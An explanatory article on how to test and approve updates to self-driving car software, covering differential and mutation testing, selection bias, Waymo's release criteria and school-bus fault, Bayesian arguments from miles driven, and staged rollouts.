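This is an evolutionary search, but it evolves the tests and leaves both versions of the driving software alone.

The researchers tested CoCoMagic on InterFuser, a research driving system that uses cameras and lidar, in the simulator CARLA. They compared the original network with a version they had retrained on additional data. In one scene, CoCoMagic put a pedestrian on the crossing and changed the weather from clear to rainy. The original version stopped at a safe distance. The retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, which gave a score of 1.14.

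CoCoMagic, a standard genetic algorithm and a random search could each run up to 500 tests per search. Over ten searches with each method, the differences CoCoMagic found had an average score of 1.55, 53% higher than the genetic algorithm's and 40% higher than the random search's. At moderate settings, CoCoMagic also found nearly twice as many distinct differences as either of the others. The genetic algorithm found more than CoCoMagic when the researchers counted only tests that were very unlike each other and accepted milder differences.

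The simulator's results can vary between runs, so whenever a version broke a rule by more than a small amount, the researchers ran the test twice more and used the median.

A search like this can produce bizarre scenes. The researchers limited this by starting from about 800 scenes recorded during earlier simulated drives and penalising tests that were too unlike them. These measures brought the tests 47% closer to the recorded scenes, but CoCoMagic found 34% fewer distinct differences, and the average score of those differences fell by 35%. A company could run the search both with and without these measures, since an unusual scene may still expose a real fault.

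CoCoMagic also produces about 29 short rules that summarise the conditions in which the versions differ. Four industry experts rated the ten most important rules 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next.

A high score shows that one version did worse than the other, but not which one, so engineers have to check whether the update made the driving worse or better. If both versions ignore the same pedestrian and do equally badly, the score is zero, and the search will miss a serious fault that the old version already had. Because the search deliberately looks for differences, the number it finds doesn't show how often they would occur on the road.

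### Checking the tests with deliberate faults

If a candidate passes every test, either it is good or the tests are too weak to expose its faults. Engineers can find out how weak the tests are by deliberately breaking copies of the software and checking whether the tests detect the faults. This is called mutation testing, and the broken copies are called mutants. They are made only to check the tests, unlike the mutations in an evolutionary search, which might produce a better version of the software.

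Shin proposes a form of mutation testing in which engineers put faults into the messages between a driving system's modules. For example, they could remove one pedestrian from the positions sent to the planner between the second and third seconds of a drive. They would choose the faults by analysing hazards, so that each one represents something that could plausibly go wrong.

There are three possible results:

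- The steering, throttle and brakes behave exactly as before in every test. Shin would treat the fault as harmless.
- The car drives differently but stays safe in every test. The fault has survived, and the engineers need a harder scenario.
- The car breaks a safety rule that the original software obeyed in the same test. The tests have caught the fault.

Suppose engineers plant 200 faults, 20 of which never affect the controls. If the tests catch 135 of the other 180, they have caught 75% of the faults that seem to matter, and the engineers can use the 45 missed faults to work out what kinds of scenario to add.

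The method's weak point is its assumption that a fault is harmless if it never affects the controls during testing. If no test contains a school bus, a fault in how the car handles school buses will never affect the controls. The method would dismiss that fault as harmless, even though it is evidence of a gap in the tests. Engineers should therefore check by hand why each "harmless" fault had no effect.

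Shin's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Studies of ordinary software have found that tests which catch simple planted faults also tend to catch complicated real ones. It is not known whether this is true of driving software.

### Why the best score is too good

Choosing the best of many candidates also favours those that score well partly by luck.

Suppose that 100 candidates are equally good and each would fail 1% of all possible scenarios. In a random sample of 10,000 scenarios, a candidate will fail 100 on average, with a standard error of about

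$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$$

If the candidates' results are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard errors better than it deserves. It will fail only about 75 scenarios and look 25% safer than it is. The error grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | How much too good the best one looks | Failures it shows (true average: 100) |
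|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 100 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 85 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 68 |

This can hide a regression. If the previous release would fail 85 scenarios on average, all 100 candidates are worse, yet the winner appears better. This happens whether an evolutionary search produced the candidates or a team retrained one network 100 times with different random seeds.

In practice the candidates usually take the same tests and fail many of the same scenarios. This reduces the error, because luck that affects them all equally doesn't help any of them win. The error is also a smaller part of the winner's lead if some candidates really are better. If their true failure counts vary by as much as luck does (a standard deviation of 10 each), the top scorer among 100 candidates will appear to have about 35 fewer failures than average, and about half of that lead will be real.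 So selecting the top scorer is still worthwhile, but its score will usually overstate how good it is.

The remedy is to test the winner again on scenarios that were not used to choose it. In the first example, the winner would then fail about 100 of 10,000 scenarios. DeepMind and Waymo kept a separate set of examples for this purpose when they evolved their pedestrian detector.

A fresh test set removes the bias but not the noise. If the two versions fail independently, the difference between the winner's 100 failures and the previous release's 85 is little more than one standard error. With 100,000 scenarios, the expected difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, which would be hard to miss.

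A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the company releases a candidate only if it fails at most 90 of the 10,000 fresh scenarios. A candidate that would fail 100 on average has about a one in six chance of passing. If the company tests ten candidates this bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 84%. The company is then using its "fresh" set to select candidates, so the results are biased again.

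Engineers can also make a test set less useful by studying its failures. If the car misses a cyclist behind a van, they should fix the problem, but once they have trained the software on that scene, the scene no longer measures how well the car handles unfamiliar cyclists. They should move it to the set of old scenarios that they rerun for every candidate, and replace it in the test set with a new one.

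The final test set will stay useful for longer if the company withholds it from the developers and tells them only whether a candidate passed. The company should also record how many candidates have taken the test, because a reviewer will want to know whether the one that passed was the first one tested or the tenth.

### Scores that miss what matters

Even an unbiased score is misleading if it measures the wrong thing. The fitness formula used by Ye and colleagues, for example, can reward a candidate for crashing more often. The rules in CoCoMagic have a similar weakness. A car that slows down sharply at night satisfies the rule about darkness, even if the driver behind has to brake hard to avoid hitting it.

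Tests of single modules can miss faults too. Shin gives the example of a car whose detector misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow because of glare. The planner is designed to drive through shadows, so the car hits the pedestrian. The planner works as specified, and the detector might still have an excellent average score. Engineers therefore need to test the modules together and make the planner more cautious when the detector's confidence is low.

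Companies also use software to judge driving, and that software makes mistakes too. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built a monitor that warns of a collision up to three seconds ahead, then used an evolutionary search to find simulated scenes in which it was wrong. Retraining the monitor on these scenes improved its predictions. They designed it for use while driving, but a company could check its automatic graders in the same way. Otherwise, a candidate might seem to improve only because the grader doesn't detect the kind of mistakes it makes.

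### Waymo's approval criteria

Waymo has published the fullest account of how a company uses such tests to decide whether to release software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new types of vehicle.

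Four of the criteria matter most for catching a regression.

**Collision avoidance testing** compares the candidate with the model of an attentive driver in emergencies. The score reflects whether a crash happens and how badly it would hurt people. Since the comparison is with the model driver, a candidate could do worse than the previous release and still pass.

**Predicted collision risk.** Waymo estimates how many collisions the candidate would have per million miles at each severity level. The estimate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what could have happened. Favarò and colleagues compare the result with human drivers, and also with earlier releases to look for regressions. This is the only one of the twelve criteria that explicitly calls for a comparison with earlier releases.

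Here is a simplified example of such an estimate, with invented numbers. Suppose that recordings of 10 million miles contain 200 near misses. Engineers replay each one many times with the candidate driving, varying how the other road users react, and the candidate crashes in 4% of the replays. That predicts 8 crashes, or 0.8 per million miles. If the previous release crashes in 3% of the same replays, its predicted rate is 0.6 per million miles, so the update raises the predicted risk by a third. But the near misses all arose from how earlier versions drove. If the candidate creates a new kind of dangerous situation, these recordings won't include it, so engineers also need simulations in which the candidate drives whole trips.

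**Rules of the road.** Waymo translates traffic laws into testable requirements and sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios. For the most important rules, it also predicts how often the candidate will break them, either per mile or per encounter. A per-mile rate can make violations in rare situations look negligible. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came from roughly 18 million miles of driving, or one every 1.5 million miles. If the cars had met 1,200 stopped school buses over that distance (an invented number), they would have broken the law at one bus in every hundred.

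For field safety, Waymo monitors its cars on the road for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service. This can't catch a fault before release, but as part of the approval, Waymo reviews whether the monitoring is working well. A company that would be slow to notice a bad release needs stronger evidence beforehand.

The other eight criteria are:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
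| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and carried out the necessary fixes |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable check for each requirement |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops wrongly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
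| High severity | How the car handles situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each reported bug, judging it by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether the company has reviewed and approved each remaining risk above "very low" |

Improving on some criteria can worsen the results on others. A candidate that stops whenever it is unsure may have fewer collisions but obstruct more traffic. Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one number, so a large gain on one criterion can't automatically cancel out a loss on another, as it can in a fitness score. People have to weigh the results, and outsiders can't check how.

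### Who decides

An expert owns each criterion, runs the tests for it and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and can limit how widely and how quickly Waymo introduces the release. A team independent of the people who run the tests writes the safety case and looks for flaws in the process.

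The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins. This rule is valuable because relaxing a target is tempting once a candidate has narrowly missed it.

Waymo has not published those targets. In the company's 2023 safety-case paper, Favarò and colleagues distinguish an acceptance criterion, which describes acceptable risk, from a validation target, the value a company uses to argue that it meets the criterion. The 2025 paper gives only the criteria. It argues that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and then on minimum values. Until they do, another company could adopt all twelve criteria and set targets so low that almost any candidate would pass.

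None of the criteria has formal priority. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable. They add that one event can block a release or restrict cars already in service, and that both have happened. This flexibility is sensible when a candidate misses a target for a trivial reason, but it also means the published rules don't require the Board to reject a candidate that is worse than the previous release.

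The independent team reduces the risk that people will approve their own work, but everyone in this process works for Waymo, which benefits from releasing on time.

### Which test could have caught the school-bus fault

The recall report explains the fault but not which tests the August 2025 release had passed, so the following is inference.

A change-impact analysis could have given the first warning. It should have listed the feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, because that feature used the changed predictions. Engineers would still have had to realise that the feature could make a car drive past a stopped school bus.

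A software fault could make Waymo cars slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault. Rerunning old school-bus scenarios in simulation could have exposed it if each test had run the whole driving system and continued until the bus retracted its stop arm.

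The number of tests matters too. If the new version wrongly drove off in 5% of its encounters with stopped buses (a hypothetical rate), 20 simulated encounters would have a 64% chance of revealing the fault, and 100 would have a more than 99% chance.

A search like CoCoMagic would probably have missed the fault, because none of its 11 existing rules concerns school buses. It would have needed a new rule, for instance that a car must not set off earlier because a bus has its stop arm out. Engineers could also have planted a fault that made the software falsely report that the car was blocking a bus. If every test had still passed, they would have known that they needed a longer school-bus scenario.

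Estimates of crash risk would probably not have revealed the fault, since Waymo knew of no collisions linked to it. The collision-avoidance tests are also poorly suited to finding it, because they begin with another road user creating a danger. The criterion on rules of the road was the most likely of Waymo's twelve to catch the fault, especially if engineers counted violations per stopped bus.

The hotfix, which NHTSA is now examining, was also a candidate and needed the same tests. Replaying the known violations could show only that it worked in those scenes. Waymo also needed to vary the scenes, for example by changing the traffic behind the car or how long the bus waited, and to test other reasons a car might set off too soon, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

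## How much the old version's record proves about the new one

Testing always leaves some doubt about a new version, so a company may point to the miles its previous release drove without a serious crash. How much those miles prove about the new version depends on how confident anyone can be that the update didn't make the software less safe.

### Proving a low death rate by driving

In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse. If every mile carries the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

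$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $pn$ reaches about 3. So the number of miles needed is

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

If the cars drive 275 million miles without a death, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is below that of human drivers. This means that cars with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, not that the cars have a 95% probability of being safe.

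Kalra and Paddock, cited in Strigini (2021), calculate that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would take about two years and eight months. By then the company will have replaced the software many times, and Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update potentially invalidates the earlier experience.

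Suppose the company issues a new release every six weeks. Each release then drives 12 million miles, and if nobody dies, we can conclude only that its death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, which is about 23 times the human rate. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the target only because they combine the miles of many different releases.

According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), people in practice tend to count either all of the old version's miles or none of them. Counting them all assumes that the update did no harm, while counting none treats even a one-line correction like a new car.

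### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets a reviewer count some of the evidence from the old version. The reviewer starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and uses Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities as the cars drive. But nobody has good grounds for choosing all those starting probabilities, and if there have been no deaths, the result depends heavily on them.

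Conservative Bayesian inference asks reviewers to state only the beliefs they can defend. Many prior distributions will fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give an example with two beliefs:

- The reviewer is 90% sure that the car meets its engineering goal, a death rate 100 times lower than the human one.
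- No car can have a death rate below one per $10^{15}$ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

The worst prior that fits puts the 90% probability exactly at the goal, since that is the highest death rate that still meets it, and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver could go undetected for a long time, while a much more dangerous one would soon kill someone and reveal the problem.

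The reviewer therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good enough, and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Over 69 million miles, a car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. Driving that distance without causing a death multiplies the odds by $0.99/0.47 \approx 2.1$, which raises them to about the 19 to 1 required.

The reviewer needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million only because they started with a strong belief. A reviewer who started out 80% sure would need about 144 million miles, and one who started out 10% sure would need 476 million. The goal matters less. If it were only ten times better than the human rate, a reviewer who started out 90% sure would need 76 million miles.

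A single death would change the result drastically. The same method would then require about 1.6 billion miles in total because, under the worst-case prior, a good car is now almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible with such a car, so it would be strong evidence that the car being tested is bad.

### Replacing Version A with Version B

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new version of the software. Version A has driven $n_A$ miles without a death, and Version B has driven $n_B$. The lowest confidence consistent with the reviewer's beliefs is

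$$c = \frac{G}{G + H + K}$$

where

$$G = (\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}$$

$$H = (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}$$

$$K = (1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}$$

The symbols are:

- $c$ is the confidence that B's death rate is no higher than the limit $p$, here the human rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile.
- $\varepsilon$ is the engineering goal for A, $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$.
- $\theta$ is the reviewer's confidence, before any driving, that A meets this goal.
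- $\varphi$ is the reviewer's confidence, also before any driving, that B is no worse than A.
- $p_l$ is the lowest death rate any car could have, $10^{-15}$.

$G$ stands for the situation where both versions meet the goal, $H$ for the one where both are too dangerous, and $K$ for the one where A is nearly perfect but the update has made B too dangerous. Each term is the probability of its situation times the chance that the situation would produce the clean records. The formula applies if $\theta + \varphi$ is more than 1. Otherwise the reviewer's beliefs are too weak to give any confidence in B.

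Take $\theta = 0.9$, $\varphi = 0.99$, 69 million clean miles for A and 19 million for B:

$$G = 0.89 \times e^{-0.0096} \approx 0.8815$$

$$H = 0.1 \times e^{-0.959} \approx 0.0383$$

$$K = 0.01 \times e^{-0.207} \approx 0.0081$$

$$c = \frac{0.8815}{0.8815+0.0383+0.0081} \approx 0.950$$

So with a 1% doubt about the update, B would need to drive 19 million miles of its own, which would take a fleet driving 2 million miles a week about ten weeks. With no doubt, B would need none, because A's miles would count in full.

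Solving the formula for other levels of confidence, with and without A's record, shows how much that record is worth:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles B needs without A's record | Miles B needs with A's 69 million | Miles saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 60 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 73 million | 39 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 17 million |

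Zhao and colleagues put the last case at around 170 million miles, a figure read from a graph. Either way, B needs far more driving than the 69 million miles that A needed, which seems absurd when the reviewer thinks B is probably at least as good. This happens because the reviewer was 90% sure that A met the goal but has stated no direct belief about whether B does. Combining that 90% with the 80% confidence that B is at least as good as A guarantees only a 70% chance that B meets the goal. A reviewer who has separate grounds for being 90% sure about B should add that belief to the calculation.

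The table also shows why a good record could not have ruled out Waymo's school-bus fault. Miles driven on earlier releases, however many, could not test whether the new prediction method would disrupt features that had worked until then.

### When a longer clean record makes the new version look worse

A longer clean record for A can increase the number of miles B needs. With 80% confidence in the update, the requirement falls to about 161 million miles when A has driven roughly 360 million, then rises to about 258 million when A has driven 10 billion miles without a death.

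This happens because a long clean record suggests that A is even better than its goal. A car that only just meets the goal would have about a one in three chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death, while a nearly perfect car would almost certainly do so. The record therefore makes $K$, the situation in which A is nearly perfect and B is dangerous, more likely relative to $G$. The reviewer said that B was probably no worse than A, but not that this would still hold if A turned out to be nearly perfect.

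With 99% confidence in the update, the new version needs no miles of its own once the old version has driven about 93 million. It needs them again only if the old version has driven more than 14 billion. A single release is unlikely to drive that far, so the renewed requirement should rarely affect a real decision.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes it by using a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement. The reviewer must be, say, 99% sure that B is no worse than A, however good A turns out to be. More clean miles for A then always raise confidence in B, but never above 99% before B has driven at all, because the 1% doubt about the update remains.

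This belief is reasonable if B is simply A with an independent safety monitor added, because B should then fail only where A would have failed too. But a monitor can do harm by braking when nothing is there, as some Teslas did after the FSD Beta 10.3 update.

The belief is much harder to defend for a retrained network, which may lose abilities the old one had. The researchers also note that an update meant to improve a car's performance does not necessarily improve its safety.

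Related work covers other beliefs a reviewer might hold. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies broader claims that a new system is at least as good as an old one. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) adds the possibility that the software has no faults at all. The absence of faults could be plausible for a small program that stops the car, but hardly for a network that drives through a city.

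Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a change of season with unchanged software. Their reviewer is 90% sure that driving in spring and summer is no more dangerous than in autumn and winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total in the warmer seasons and 14% in the colder ones. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates for later work, and a release in spring would change both the software and the conditions.

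### A series of updates

Small doubts add up when a company updates its software often. If each of 12 updates has an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that all of them are is

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$$

If each update has an 80% chance of being no worse, the chance that all 12 are no worse is about 7%. The assumption of independence makes little difference in the 99% case, because the chance that at least one of the 12 is worse can't exceed 12% even if the updates' chances are linked.

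The last version could still be no worse than the first if a later update made up for an earlier loss, so 89% is a minimum for comparing the two. If a reviewer treats all 12 updates as one change and uses 89% in the formula, the final version needs about 126 million clean miles of its own, compared with 19 million after a single update. Driving that far would take the fleet more than a year, and by then there would be more updates.

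This calculation ignores the miles driven by the versions in between, which should count as some evidence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues left the general problem of a series of changes unsolved in 2022. For now, a reviewer can't add up the miles of 12 releases and treat the total as the record of the last one.

### Why fewer takeovers don't prove safety

A company might argue instead that its software has been getting steadily safer. Test drivers take over when something goes wrong, and these takeovers, called disengagements, are far more common than serious crashes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. These models estimate how quickly failures are becoming rarer and predict when the next ones will occur. The researchers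 found them useful for planning road tests.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain why a fall in driver takeovers can't show that a car is safe. Drivers sometimes take over without needing to, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without a crash. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and watch it less closely, so takeovers could fall partly because drivers are failing to step in. If regulators judged companies by the number of takeovers, the companies would have a reason to discourage them.

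Even if danger could be measured perfectly, an improving trend wouldn't mean that every update is an improvement. Suppose dangerous errors fall from 10 to 8 to 6.4 per 100,000 miles over three releases. A model that continues the trend will predict about 5.1 for the fourth, even if that release contains a serious new fault. The prediction will change only after the fault starts causing errors on the road.

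A trend can still help a reviewer decide how much to trust a candidate before it drives, if someone first removes unnecessary takeovers from the data and adds the dangers that drivers missed. The model's past predictions should also have been right about as often as its stated confidence implied. Researchers have rarely checked this at the 99% level, which matters most here.

### Confidence bootstrapping

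A company can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before every release, but it can try to justify a smaller amount of driving after release first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this idea for aircraft. Flight tests can't show that an aircraft type will never have a catastrophic software failure in its lifetime, which may include 100 million flights or more. The tests may still give enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Six safe months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

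*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this into a method for deciding how fast a fleet of self-driving cars may grow. The company chooses the highest probability of an accident it will accept, and the method calculates how much further the fleet can drive before reaching it. This limit, called the confidence horizon, increases as the cars drive without accidents.

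A formula from Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, can illustrate the method. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a version will never cause a certain kind of accident, and says nothing about how dangerous it is otherwise. The version has driven $n$ miles without such an accident. The chance that it will drive another $m$ miles without one is at least

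$$\min_{x}\ \frac{0.9 + 0.1(1-x)^{n+m}}{0.9 + 0.1(1-x)^{n}}$$

where $x$ is the probability of an accident per mile if the version does have a fault. If the fleet drives a tenth as far again, the chance of an accident is at most about 0.4%. If it drives as far again, the limit is 2.6%, and if it drives ten times as far, 7.3%.

So a company that accepts a 2.6% risk could double the miles driven at each stage, as long as no accident occurs. It also has to convert miles into time. After a million miles without an accident, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week can continue for ten weeks before its next review, or five weeks if the company doubles the fleet at the start of that period.

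The first stage depends entirely on the reviewer's initial belief, since there are no clean miles yet. If that belief is wrong, people on the road will be exposed to the fault before the company finds out. Also, if the company updates the software after six weeks, a ten-week horizon calculated for the old version no longer applies unless there is good evidence that the new version is no worse.

### After a failure

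When software fails a test and the fault is fixed, keeping the old results can be stricter than discarding them and starting the count again. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper discusses earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who showed this. In one of their examples, the software needs 4,602 successes in a row if it has never failed. If it has failed once, it needs 9,229 attempts in total, counting those before the failure and assuming that the fix made no difference.

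If the failure came on attempt 4,000, the software would need another 5,229 successes, more than if the count had restarted. Requiring the extra successes is a sensible precaution for a hotfix, because engineers can't be certain that it removed the fault. Littlewood and Wright started by assuming that every failure rate was equally likely. When Salako and Muhammad replaced this uniform prior with the worst prior that matched it on a few probabilities, the software generally needed several times as many successes.

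The records may also leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can mistakenly intervene when the car is driving safely or fail to intervene when the car is in danger. Some logs record that the monitor made a mistake but not which kind.

If there have been no mistakes, it doesn't matter whether an analysis counts each kind of mistake separately or uses only the total. After even one mistake, the choice can make a huge difference. In one example, the analysis that used only the total required about a thousandth as much further evidence as the one that counted each kind separately.

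In another example, the reviewer had not ruled out that a good monitor would make only false alarms. Under the worst-case prior, missing a real danger would therefore prove that the monitor was bad, and no amount of further success could restore the reviewer's confidence. Analyzing only the total number of errors would have hidden this possibility and allowed confidence to recover.

Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of mistakes and using the lowest. It's better to record the type of each mistake, but this can be hard. If the monitor makes the car brake, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. The results apply only between significant software updates.

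### Where the beliefs come from

Conservative Bayesian inference keeps reviewers from relying on assumptions they never meant to make, but it can't correct a wrong belief that they state. If someone claims to be 99% sure that an update is harmless when 80% would be more realistic, the calculated requirement will be 19 million miles instead of 177 million.

One source for this belief is the company's history of updates. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its updates make the cars more dangerous, the company would need about 300 updates in a row without a regression, which would take almost 35 years at one update every six weeks. It would also have to detect every regression, including small ones. And the history would be weak evidence about an unusually large change, such as replacing a whole network.

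Simulation, regression tests and an analysis of what the update affects can provide further support. Zhao and colleagues also suggest relying on simple safety systems that engineers can check by conventional methods, without machine learning. None of this evidence converts automatically into a figure such as 99%. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge that how best to obtain even these limited beliefs from different kinds of evidence is still an open question.

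A reviewer should therefore repeat the calculation with several defensible values. If the decision is the same at 95% and 99%, the exact number doesn't matter. If it changes, the company needs better evidence about the update, which the old version's miles can't provide.

### Whether one mile is like another

All these calculations treat miles as independent and equally risky. But in real driving, a sudden storm can cause one mistake after another, and a car may drive for months in easy conditions without meeting the situation that would expose a fault.

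*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when a reviewer doubts that test results are independent. In some cases, a growing run of tests without failures eventually reduces the reviewer's confidence in the software. A long run of successes could mean either that the software is reliable or that the tests all took place in easy conditions. If the reviewer's initial confidence is too low, more driving of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

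Miles are also a poor measure of experience with rare situations. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If the cars met 1,200 stopped buses in 18 million miles, as in the earlier invented example, 3,000 encounters would take 45 million miles. An update to how the software predicts traffic would then make all 3,000 doubtful as evidence about the new version. The company could still test the new version by replaying the recorded encounters in simulation, even if they no longer counted as proof.

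## Releasing in stages and withdrawing a bad version

If a company can't prove in advance that a new version is safe, it can limit how many people the version could hurt while the company gathers evidence. In a staged rollout, it installs the version in a small part of the fleet first, then in more cars if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, it can return the cars to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback.

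### What a company can limit

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how the release will reach the road. Favarò and colleagues describe four things it can control:

- Driving conditions. The Board can approve a release but leave out a new condition, such as denser fog, until the company is more confident about it.
- Timing. Waymo installs the release gradually across the fleet and in each city, following a plan written for that release, and monitors the cars more closely at the start.
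- Total distance. A cap on the fleet's mileage limits exposure.
- Each city's share of that distance. Waymo may approve driving in rain up to a certain intensity everywhere, but some cities get more rain than others. It can allow fewer miles where it is less sure how the cars will cope.

A mileage cap limits the harm even if nobody notices a fault. In the earlier example of Positive Trust Balance, the previous release had 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, and the candidate could plausibly have up to 1.6. If the company lets the candidate drive 5 million miles before the next review, it should expect at most about 2 extra injury crashes.

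A company can also limit early rides to its own employees. Waymo planned to do this on Phoenix freeways before opening the trips to customers, according to Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’*. Employees can agree to the risk, but the trips also expose nearby drivers without their consent.

Favarò and colleagues give no figures for these limits, and it's hard to find even this much detail from other developers. Cruise's *December 2022 Software Release* (2022) announced an update that had already reached the company's driverless fleet. It listed improvements such as 15% better "discomfort braking", but outsiders can't tell from such a list how carefully a company introduced the update. Giaimo and Berger describe a step-by-step rollout of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but they mean that Tesla added features over time, not that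 it released an update to growing shares of the fleet.

### How long a bad version takes to show up

Suppose that injury crashes normally happen once per million miles and that a new version doubles the rate. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Over 10 million miles, the company should expect 10 crashes from a normal version and 20 from the bad one. The actual number $X$ varies by chance, so the company sets an alarm at 16 crashes. If the crashes are independent, the Poisson distribution gives

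$$P(X \ge 16 \mid \text{10 expected}) \approx 5\%$$

$$P(X \ge 16 \mid \text{20 expected}) \approx 84\%$$

The alarm therefore has about a 5% chance of going off for a normal version and an 84% chance of catching the doubling.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 10 million miles in two and a half weeks. If only 5% of the cars have the new version, they drive 200,000 miles a week and need 50 weeks to cover the same distance. A bad version will have caused about 10 extra injury crashes after 10 million miles in either case, so the staged rollout only spreads them over a year.

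A first stage without an injury crash is weak evidence that a version is safe. In two weeks, 5% of the fleet drives 400,000 miles. A normal version has a 67% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, and the bad version has a 45% chance.

The results are very different for more common events and for rarer ones. This table assumes that the new version doubles the rates of deaths, injury crashes and hard braking alike, and that the company always sets its alarm at 16 events when it expects 10:

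| What the company counts | Normal rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time with the whole fleet | Time with 5% of the fleet | Extra injury crashes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.01 | 1 billion | 4.8 years | 96 years | 1,000 |
| Injury crashes | 1 | 10 million | 2.5 weeks | 50 weeks | 10 |
| Hard braking | 100 | 100,000 | 4 hours | 3.5 days | 0.1 |

Counting hard braking would reveal a bad update before it had caused one extra injury crash on average, whereas counting deaths would not help catch it.

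A staged rollout helps most after the alarm, while engineers find out whether the problem is real. If that takes a week, a bad version running in the whole fleet will cause about 4 extra injury crashes, compared with about 0.2 if it runs in only 5% of the fleet.

### Warning events

Koopman and Wagner want companies to act on near misses. They also recommend safety performance indicators, measurements linked to the claims in the safety case. For example, if the safety case relies on the car detecting pedestrians 80 metres away, the company can measure the actual detection distance on the road and investigate any decrease.

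A warning event is useful only if it becomes more common as the danger grows. A version that overlooks pedestrians will brake hard for them less often, so its hard-braking count may fall while it becomes more dangerous. The company therefore needs several indicators, and at least some shouldn't depend on what the new version detects. It could, for instance, have a separate program search the recordings for pedestrians who came too close to the car.

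Some faults are obvious to anyone in the car. Tesla's early-access customers sent in 39 reports within two days of the release of FSD Beta 10.3, which gave false collision warnings, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that internal testing can't cover every hardware configuration in all conditions, "hence public beta", as NDTV (2021) reported. This is a good argument for a small first stage, but a weaker excuse for missing a fault that engineers might have found by waking a parked car.

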